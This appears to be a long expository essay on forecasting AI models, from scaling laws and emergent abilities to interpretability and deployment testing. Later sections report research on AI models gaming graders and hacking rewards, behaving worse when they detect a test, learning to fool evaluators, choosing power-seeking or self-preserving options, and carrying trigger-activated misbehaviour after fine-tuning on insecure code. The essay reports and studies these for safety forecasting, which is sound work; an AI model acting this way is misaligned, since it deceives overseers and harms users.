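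To forecast what people will do under a new condition, a forecaster needs to know how that condition affects them. Pichler and colleagues could work out much of the lockdown's effect from the links between industries. GPT-4 could predict the results of many experiments it had not seen, but these were survey experiments of a familiar kind. These successes are not a reason to expect accurate forecasts when a change alters how people make choices.

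## Predicting large AI models from smaller ones

Training a large language model costs too much for a developer to do it several times and keep the best result. Developers therefore train a series of much smaller networks first and extrapolate from their results. As surrogates, these networks have two advantages over a model of a lake or an economy. They learn from the same kind of data and by the same method as the large network, and developers can check the forecast as soon as the large network is trained.

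### Forecasting the loss of a large run

A language model learns to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, in a vast collection of text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Loss usually falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computation, or "compute", for training. A *scaling law* is a formula fitted to that curve:

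*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−*α*)

- *C* is the training compute, roughly six operations for every token the network reads, multiplied by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it).
- *L*(*C*) is the loss after training with that much compute.
- *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because even a perfect predictor cannot know which word a writer will choose.
- *A* sets the size of the avoidable loss.
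- *α* sets how quickly the avoidable loss shrinks as compute grows.

Suppose three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, or 0.8 times as much. If that ratio holds, the next four tenfold increases will lower the loss by about 0.26, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13, and a run with a million units will reach a loss of 2.02. The fitted constants are *E* = 1.5, *A* = 2 and *α* ≈ 0.097. The large model would typically give the right token a probability of about 13 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the best small one.

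Extrapolating this far magnifies small errors. If the third run had reached 2.79 instead of 2.78, the same calculation would give 2.11 for the large run, and the estimate of *E* would rise from 1.5 to 1.72. Developers therefore fit the curve to more than three runs and try to keep the rest of the training method the same.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known early success. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast its final loss on computer code that was not in the training data. OpenAI reported that the forecast was highly accurate. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because the company did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute.

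OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method works only for problems that the small models sometimes solve, because scores that are all zero show no trend to extrapolate.

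OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. One test, Hindsight Neglect, checks whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022 Deep Ganguli and others pointed out that a model's overall performance can be predictable even though its skill at a specific task appears abruptly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and others, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and adds that nobody would have predicted such an ability directly by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of the sums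 right and one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, but one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the way researchers score the answers can create the jump. Suppose an answer has *L* tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, the whole answer is right with probability *p*^*L*. For a 30-token answer this gives:

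| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

Progress looks steady when measured by the number of wrong tokens, but counting only whole correct answers shows almost no progress and then rapid success. A small test makes the change look even sharper. With 100 questions, a model whose true score is 0.1 per cent has about a nine in ten chance of getting every answer wrong, so it appears to lack the ability entirely.

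Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on multiplication and addition with models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict score but added many more test questions, the small models also did better than chance. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scores. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full marks if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and no marks otherwise. They
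 also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

These results show that a jump on a graph is weak evidence of a jump inside the model. They do not show that every jump is an artefact, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly did not claim that. The strict score still matters because a program with one wrong token may not run at all, so for its user the useful ability arrives between the second and third rows of the table. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a similar objection, that a continuous curve still contains a jump that matters if the model goes from below a baseline to above it.

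Accurate forecasts of accuracy per token can in principle show when the useful ability will arrive, but the strict score magnifies errors in those forecasts. If the forecast is 0.95 and the true value could be from 0.94 to 0.96, the share of correct answers could be from 16 to 29 per cent. The assumption that token errors are independent also fails in practice, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, because one mistake often leads to others.

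Some jumps in performance remain even with finer scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and others tracked performance on two multiple-choice tests as loss fell. Performance began to improve only after the loss dropped below a certain value, even when they measured the probability given to the correct answer instead of accuracy. If such a threshold exists, small models that haven't reached it give little indication of how larger models will perform.

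*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking any claimed jump in several ways before calling it emergence. Researchers should try a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the wording, remove worked examples from the prompt, and look inside the network for changes that precede the visible improvement. These checks would catch many false alarms, but most require a model that already has the ability, so they help more with explaining a jump than with forecasting one.

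### From loss to test scores

Multiple-choice tests seem easier to forecast than long answers, because the model only has to pick an option. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that they are still surprisingly difficult. They examined five families of models on twelve such tests and followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score:

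1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written.
2. Convert the logarithm back into a probability.
3. Divide it by the total probability of the options on offer, to get the correct option's share.
4. Give one mark if the correct option has the largest share, and none otherwise.

For each question, they measured how strongly the result of each step correlated with training compute. On a test of school science, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. After the third step, only about 40 per cent did, and the fourth step weakened the correlation further. The other tests showed a similar pattern.

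Scores on multiple-choice questions are hard to predict because they depend on the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the most tempting wrong one 0.01. A larger model may give them 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the correct option has doubled, as a scaling law might predict, but the score has fallen from one to zero. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change. Smoother scores have the same problem if they still depend on the wrong options. The *Brier score*, which adds up squared errors in the probabilities, restored little of the lost predictability.

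Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a collection of 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to see how often a simple law links loss to task performance. Forecasts of loss had worked well for that collection, even from experiments that used 300 times less compute. But only 18 of the 46 tasks (39 per cent) improved smoothly, as a linear law would predict after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear curve, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

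The results depended on the experimental setup as well as the task. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance showed no steady trend in one group of models but a clear one in another. The groups differed in details such as model design and the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend was invisible in one group only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Measuring loss on a different collection of text could even change which training data appeared better.

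The 39 per cent figure is the share of tasks that fitted one kind of law in one collection of fairly small models. A different formula might fit some of the other tasks, so the figure isn't the share of abilities that anyone could forecast. Lourie and colleagues suggest that better techniques may overcome the difficulty. Until then, their results are a good reason not to assume that a law that held for one task will hold for another.

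Part of the irregularity comes from comparing models trained on different text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites research showing that models with equal loss have similar abilities if the training data stay the same, even when they differ in size, design or how they divide text into tokens. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work in which models with almost identical loss performed quite differently. Loss is therefore a useful guide to ability within a controlled series of models but is less reliable across the industry, where every developer uses its own data.

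### Training runs that differ only by chance

Most scaling graphs show one training run at each size. Training starts from random parameter values and uses the data in random order, so a second run of the same size would produce a different network. The two networks would have nearly the same loss, but they may differ greatly in a particular ability.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers, using 200 random seeds (numbers that determine the random choices) at each network size. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that learned to add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with network size, but the most common result jumped suddenly from failure to success.

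Suppose, for example, that successful training runs score 90 per cent and failed ones 5 per cent. If a larger network raises the chance of success from 30 to 70 per cent, the average score rises from about 31 to 65 per cent. But the most common result jumps from 5 to 90 per cent, and anyone who trains one network of each size is quite likely to see that jump. With other random seeds, the same task can show a smooth rise or even a decline.

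Zhao and colleagues found the same split in language models. Training these from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so they reset the top of an existing model with half a billion parameters and retrained it with 80 different random seeds. The new training data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the data, some runs scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the right format, while others did at least as well as random guessing. A model three times as large learned the format with every seed.

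The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss on the test questions, so strict scoring cannot fully explain it. But loss on ordinary training text varied smoothly from run to run and formed a single cluster. A developer could therefore forecast a model's training loss accurately and still not know which group the model would fall into.

Such splits are most likely in small networks that are barely large enough to learn a task, and retraining a model's top layers is not the same as training the whole model from the start. Nobody has repeated the largest training runs often enough to see how much the resulting models' abilities vary by chance. If they do vary, a scaling law for a single run is not enough, because the developer would also need to estimate the probability that a run succeeds. That would take many runs, just as studying the evolution of citrate-eating bacteria took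 many populations. Zhao and colleagues also found that the smallest size at which any run succeeds can be well below the size at which most do, so a single failed run is poor evidence that networks of that size cannot learn the task.

### Forecasts of test scores that worked

Several methods have nevertheless predicted test scores well enough to be useful. *Model ladders*, which date from 2024, fit two formulas to results from a series of small models. The first predicts the loss on a task from a model's size and the amount of training data, and the second predicts accuracy from that loss. In the first trial, the ladder used 1 per cent of the compute of its two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts were within 2 percentage points on four multiple-choice tasks. On four others, where scores were often noisier, the average error was 6.9 points. Smaller ladders used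 less compute but were usually less accurate.

A developer choosing between two sets of training data may not need the score itself. In 2025 Ian Magnusson and others released DataDecide, a set of models trained on 25 different collections of text. The ranking of the collections at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two collections at 1 billion parameters about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. None of the eight scaling-law methods they tried gave better decisions for the same compute than comparing models at one small size. This is a short extrapolation, but many decisions in training are of this kind.

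Outsiders can forecast a model's performance without training any models themselves. Yangjun Ruan and others, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), collected the test scores of about 100 public models and found that a few underlying abilities explained most of the differences. They assumed that developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into these abilities, but that the abilities predict performance on harder tasks similarly across developers. They could forecast several supposedly emergent skills from weaker models, and use simpler tests to predict how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents.

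Public scores can make performance look more predictable than it is, because newer models may have had extra training on material resembling the tests. This can also make it harder to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. A controlled ladder avoids these problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates an upper range for the scores that models with a given amount of compute can reach after further training, and examines whether that boundary stays stable over time. This bound is useful for judging how capable a model could become, but it could fail if developers find a better training method.

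*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network trained on the histories of public models. The network uses a model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens to predict how its accuracy will change as training continues. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped law. The network also worked for model families and tasks it had not seen. This supports Lourie and colleagues' suspicion that no single simple curve fits every task, but forecasters who use the network give up a formula that people can inspect.

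Another approach predicts a model's success from what each question demands. In 2025 Lexin Zhou and others rated about 16,000 test questions on 18 scales, such as the amount of reasoning or specialist knowledge required. By comparing these ratings with a model's past results, they predicted which new questions it would answer correctly. They did this better than methods that used only the questions' text, especially on unfamiliar tasks. But the method needs results from the model itself, so it doesn't use small models to predict how a large one will perform before it is trained.

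Most of these successes are on multiple-choice tests or other tasks where small models already show some ability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* notes that earlier scaling-law methods had not been tested on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. These tasks are closer to the abilities people now want to forecast.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers now also use a lot of compute for *reinforcement learning*, which has a model attempt tasks and adjusts its parameters to increase its reward. Forecasting the result is a newer problem than forecasting loss. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. With stable training methods, performance followed an S-shaped curve, and a curve fitted to the early part of a run closely matched the rest of the run. Some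 design choices changed only how quickly a model improved, while others changed the level at which it stopped improving.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the S-shaped law as

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

where *R* is the score after compute *C*, *R*₀ the starting score and *A* the final plateau. The model has made half of its possible gain at *C*_mid, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Many runs stop long before the plateau, so some researchers use a simpler law in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, both laws fitted the observed runs almost perfectly.

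A good fit does not show which law to trust further on. Take an S-shaped curve that starts at 20 per cent and levels off at 80, with *B* = 1, and a simple law with the same score and slope at the midpoint:

| Compute (midpoint = 1) | S-shaped law | Same gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 68% | 71% |
| 16 | 76% | 92% |
| 32 | 78% | 102% |

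The first three rows are not enough to choose between the laws, although one law eventually predicts an impossible score. In the measured results, forecasts for mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the compute used for fitting, but those for coding and planning varied more because training was noisier.

Researchers have extrapolated further with games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), forecasts for two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, held for training runs with up to 100 times more compute. The forecasts covered performance, the best division of resources and the best training settings. The choice of score again mattered, because Elo ratings, which rank chess players by their results, were much more predictable than the average reward per game. Despite the overall trend, the best network size for Craftax did not rise steadily with compute.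 Both games can generate endless new levels by fixed rules, which may make them easier to forecast than the varied tasks used to train language models.

### Is it emergence in the sense of complexity science?

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares the appearance of new abilities in AI models to phase transitions, such as water freezing at a certain temperature. Krakauer and colleagues doubt the comparison. Temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines billions of interdependent parameters with a huge and varied body of text. It is also unclear whether the models have distinct phases, or whether a jump in test scores reflects any reorganisation inside the network.

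Krakauer and colleagues hold that emergence requires a new, coarse-grained description that still predicts what the system does, as when engineers predict how water flows without following each molecule. A sudden change is neither necessary nor sufficient. A computer program may fail until someone writes its last line and then work perfectly, but nobody would call its success emergent.

They list five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present:

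- Adding more parts produces a new organisation that has a simpler description.
- A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces a new organisation of this kind.
- The system uses compressed internal representations to work better or more efficiently.
- It finds a new set of basic elements with which to encode regularities.
- What it learns from one task helps it with different tasks.

Most claims about language models rest on test scores alone, which cannot establish the first four signs. Evidence of the fifth is hard to interpret when nobody outside the company knows what the training data contained. Evidence from inside the networks is more promising. A model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello appeared to form an internal representation of the board. But later work described that representation as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and Krakauer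 and colleagues found only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves.

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish systems like water, in which simple parts produce complex behaviour by themselves, from systems that absorb structure from a complex environment, as language models do. Because training adjusts every parameter towards the desired behaviour, a model's ability may be better described as learned than as emergent. Emergence is still possible, and they also see it in brains and flocks of birds, but researchers have to show what changed inside the network.

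This standard is stricter than the ordinary definition of emergence. Under the ordinary definition, addition is emergent in any network that can add, because no single parameter can do it, whether the skill appeared suddenly or exactly when predicted. Wei and his co-authors used yet another definition, which depends on what people could have extrapolated from smaller models. As with Bedau's weak emergence, an ability could stop counting as emergent in this sense when a forecaster finds a better metric or formula.

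If an ability met Krakauer and colleagues' standard, it might be easier to forecast, because researchers could follow a few internal variables instead of billions of parameters. Researchers do not yet have a general theory of this kind. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in advance which tasks language models will learn just by getting larger and which require a new internal organisation.

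## Predicting deployed AI agents from tests and copies

An AI *agent* is a system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions such as searching the web, running programs or sending messages, and uses the results to choose its next action. A forecast of an agent's test scores shows what it may be able to do, but not how it will behave once people rely on it. To predict that behavior, developers examine the language model's internal workings or run a copy of the agent in a test. They may also assume that a thousand agents will behave like the one they tested.

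### Can researchers predict an agent from its internals?

*Interpretability* research tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how they produce its output. In 2022 Peter Park, who had studied complex systems in biology and social science, argued that detailed interpretability work was unlikely to give reliable predictions about very capable AI. Beckage and colleagues had claimed that ecosystems are computationally irreducible, for reasons such as their great number of interactions, and Park expected those reasons to hold for a large network acting in the world. If so, the most efficient way to predict an agent would be to run it in exactly the environment in question, rather than to analyze its internals.

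Park cited the Human Brain Project as a warning. He blamed this $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from individual neurons upwards on a failure to respect irreducibility. But the critics he quoted called the project premature, which suggests that neuroscientists knew too little about the brain, not that the brain allows no shortcut. AI researchers can read every parameter of their networks, but Park expected this advantage to speed up interpretability only moderately.

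Researchers can also copy a network exactly, which no ecologist can do with a lake. The copy produces the same output when given the same input and random choices, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Researchers can stop the copy, change one word of the input and run it again. Even if the network's computation is irreducible, it is not the main obstacle to prediction, because a copy can finish it before the original acts.

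The environment is much harder to copy. If an agent handling a company's email takes 20 actions a day, and each action can lead to any of ten kinds of reply, a single day can unfold in 10²⁰ ways. People may also write differently when they learn that an agent reads their replies. Running a copy works well for situations the tester can reproduce, but gives no direct information about situations nobody has thought of.

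Facts about a network's internals could help in such cases if they hold across many situations. Park accepted that coarse-grained models can make robust but limited predictions about irreducible systems. He was thinking of models from game theory and of simple safety measures, such as restricting what an agent can do. Researchers can also coarse-grain a network's internals. If one measurement shows that the model has become more likely to deceive people, they may not need to predict every sentence it writes.

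### Are neural networks complex adaptive systems?

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems, and that attempts to control such systems often have unintended effects. For example, new roads attract new drivers, and low doses of antibiotics help bacteria evolve resistance. He doubted that ordinary engineering would prevent similar surprises in AI. Interactions and feedback make complex systems hard to divide into the separate modules that engineers like to build from. Engineers also value spare components, but a network that learns several copies of the same function is harder to analyse.

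Steinhardt was particularly concerned about emergent goals, which a system pursues although nobody gave them to it or to any of its parts. Many organisations, for instance, act to preserve themselves and grow. He also warned against training a model with careless evaluators first and better ones later, because the model might learn to fool the first group and then become better at deception as the supervision improved.

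One reader replied that the argument was partly circular, because people tend to call systems complex when they are hard to understand and control. Steinhardt's definition avoids this because it refers to interaction and adaptation, not difficulty. His evidence is more vulnerable, because he chose examples in which control had failed. But planners can sometimes relieve congestion by closing the road that causes it, as Braess's paradox shows. The reader also pointed out that most of the examples describe a single attempt, whereas people who try repeatedly can learn from the results.

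Steinhardt himself raised the objection that neurons in a network, unlike drivers or bacteria, are not adaptive agents. He replied that groups of neurons might behave like agents, much as a compulsion in a human brain can resist attempts to remove it. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) represent agents as probability distributions over outcomes and develop a mathematical theory of how smaller agents could combine into a larger one. They prove that combining can make every member better off, by the theory's own measure, if there are at least three possible outcomes but not if there are only two. The theory makes the idea of subagents more precise, but it is not evidence that existing networks contain them.

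Steinhardt's other, stronger reply was that a network interacts with users, other AI systems and the internet, which do adapt. During training, each parameter changes in response to errors that depend on all the others. Afterwards developers usually keep the parameters fixed, so the network adapts only in the sense that its output depends on its recent input. But the larger system of model, users and developers keeps changing. The AI Safety Book, a textbook, concludes that AI safety is a "wicked problem", which needs continuing effort and flexible strategies.

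Calling a network a complex adaptive system gives developers a reason to look for side effects when they change it, but they cannot predict from the label what those effects will be or how large.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often adapt a finished model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning a model on one task can unexpectedly change its behavior on others. In 2025 Jan Betley and others fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained insecure code. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, in which it praised dictators and recommended crimes. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

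The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 that Betley's team had fixed in advance. Pulzo's *Investigan el comportamiento de la IA por sugerir matar maridos*, a news report on the version of the study in *Nature*, adds that the original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers in the tests, and that the rate rose to 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1.

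A control experiment used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it as material for a security course. A model trained this way showed little of the broad misalignment, so the effect depended on the apparent reason for writing the code as well as on the code itself. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes another experiment, in which the training examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular trigger. The model then behaved badly only when it met the trigger, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

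Betley's team discovered the effect by accident. After publication, many people called it obvious, but *On Emergent Misalignment* reports that Owain Evans, one of the team, said they had surveyed researchers who did not know the results, and those researchers had not expected them. The survey is evidence that experts at the time lacked a good model of how fine-tuning generalises, but not that the effect was unpredictable in principle.

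*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reproduced emergent misalignment in other settings. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on incorrect advice about any of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, but not after fine-tuning on correct advice about the same subjects. Subtle mistakes had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment in a reasoning model. In one case, fine-tuning on only 120 examples of secure code reversed the effect, reducing the misalignment rate to 0.1 per cent.

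Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is and what causes it. Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, on the original code datasets. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, so the educational version did not work as a control as it had in GPT-4o. *Position* (2026) reports rates of 5.9 and 4.5 per cent after training on two sets of unusual but harmless preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. These rates are similar to some that other researchers had found after training on insecure code. At rates this low, misaligned answers may reflect a general disturbance of the model rather than anything malicious in the data.

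*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment seemed to vanish after a few good training examples largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when different judges or thresholds score the same answers. It also notes that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. These results make it hard to forecast a new model's rate from published rates. The original warning to developers still holds, because a model can change outside the task they trained it on.

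### Internal warning signs

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause of the misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. Theirs had 2.1 million features. They looked for the cause as follows:

1. Measure how much each feature's average activity rose after fine-tuning on bad data.
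2. Take the 1,000 most promising features and artificially strengthen each one in the original model, to see whether it causes misaligned answers.
3. Weaken the features that do so in the fine-tuned models, to see whether the misaligned answers disappear.
4. Find the texts that activate these features most strongly, to work out what they represent.

The most influential feature, which Wang and colleagues called the "toxic persona", responded to speech by morally questionable characters. They argue that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that strengthening a malicious character is one way to make insecure code or bad advice more likely, but also affects the model's answers on other subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models.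 Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in previously well-behaved models.

The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. With 5 per cent bad examples, the feature was already substantially more active, although the behaviour tests found no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared when the share of bad examples reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

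This is good evidence against a strong version of Park's claim, although the task was relatively easy. Wang and colleagues already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had questions that brought it out, and compared two versions of a model separated by a short period of training. Finding an unknown problem after months of varied training would be harder. Even without questions about misalignment, the relevant features were among the 100 whose activity rose most on the training examples, but someone would still have had to recognise which of the 100 mattered.

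Other researchers have tried to forecast the effect before fine-tuning begins. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question could help predict how well aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. Nadaf calculated the first adjustment that fine-tuning would make to the parameters and measured how far it would shift the model towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. These measurements correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shifts over up to 375 training steps.

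Nadaf found that most of that correlation came from differences between questions, because answers to some questions change more easily than others under any training. It did not identify which datasets would make the model malicious. Before any fine-tuning, he also extracted a pattern of internal activity associated with reckless characters. Removing this pattern throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. However, removing the reckless pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment.

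These methods predict a shift in an agent's general behaviour, and they work best when researchers can check the internal measurement against known cases. None of them predicts an agent's exact actions in a new environment, which Park thought interpretability could not do.

### Small tests and rare behaviour

A behaviour test is usually much smaller than the deployment it represents. If 1,000 test queries produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or 3,000 failures in a million queries. A developer could run more tests, but popular models answer billions of queries.

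In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring its *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a dangerous request once might comply if someone asked a thousand times, because its output is partly random. The researchers can often calculate the elicitation probability directly from the probabilities the model gives to each word, without waiting for the behaviour to occur.

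Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large *n*, it often follows the law

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *K* · *n*^(−*c*)

where *K* and *c* are constants fitted to the ten highest values in the test. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of *Q* by the same fraction. If that fraction is one half, a test might give the first two rows below and forecast the others:

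| Number of queries (*n*) | Elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A tester who took one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure. Yet among 100,000 similar queries, the worst one would be expected to cause a failure about 1 time in 10. The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the second row were 1 in 25,000, the last row would be about 1 in 21 instead of 1 in 10.

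Even if no single query is especially dangerous, many small risks can add up. With elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure give a 63 per cent chance that at least one fails.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several of Anthropic's Claude models. They had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples and checked them against the remaining queries. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent across all sample sizes. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, while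 a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so in 72 per cent.

They also forecast how often a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action in multiple-choice questions, given instructions written for many jobs. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method. On the more important questions, where no instruction in the sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, the average errors were 14 and 18 points. A model's choice between two listed options may also be a poor guide to what it would do as an agent.

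These results show that extrapolation from a small test can work when future queries are of the same kind as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift between the test and deployment. People who want to misuse a model will change their queries when the first ones fail, and ordinary users will find new uses for it. The forecasts also covered only about a thousand times as many queries as the sample, far fewer than the billions that a popular model receives.

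A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in ordinary use, which makes the test less representative. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 Anthropic study in which Richard Qi and others trained a version of Claude on the most faulty automatically graded tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat and hack on graded tasks. On other questions it was no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the team could get it to behave harmfully by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

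In this case the bad behaviour spread from one graded task to others but not to conversations in general, unlike the effect of insecure code in Betley's study. A developer who tested the model only in ordinary conversation would have missed the problem, and one who tested it only with a visible grader would have overestimated how badly it behaved with ordinary users. To test it usefully, a developer would need to include both conditions and estimate how often each occurs after release.

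### From one agent to many

Even a representative test of one agent may not show how a group will behave. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied groups of language-model agents that had to agree on a name. Most experiments used groups of 24 agents and ten possible names, each a single letter. The program repeatedly paired two agents at random and asked each to choose a letter. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five interactions, but its instructions did not mention a wider group.

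Groups of agents built from each of four AI models settled on a single letter as a name. Groups built from three of the models took about 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. A simple mathematical model of how people form conventions described the process well. It was therefore easy to predict that a group would agree, but harder to predict which letter it would choose.

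Some letters won much more often than others, even in groups of agents that showed no preference in their first choice. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, agents built on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. By the third interaction, they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time.

The bias came from how agents responded to their history. An agent that had chosen M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85 per cent of the time. When the order was Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Agents nearly always kept a name that had just succeeded, so a small advantage for M grew as it led to more successes with M.

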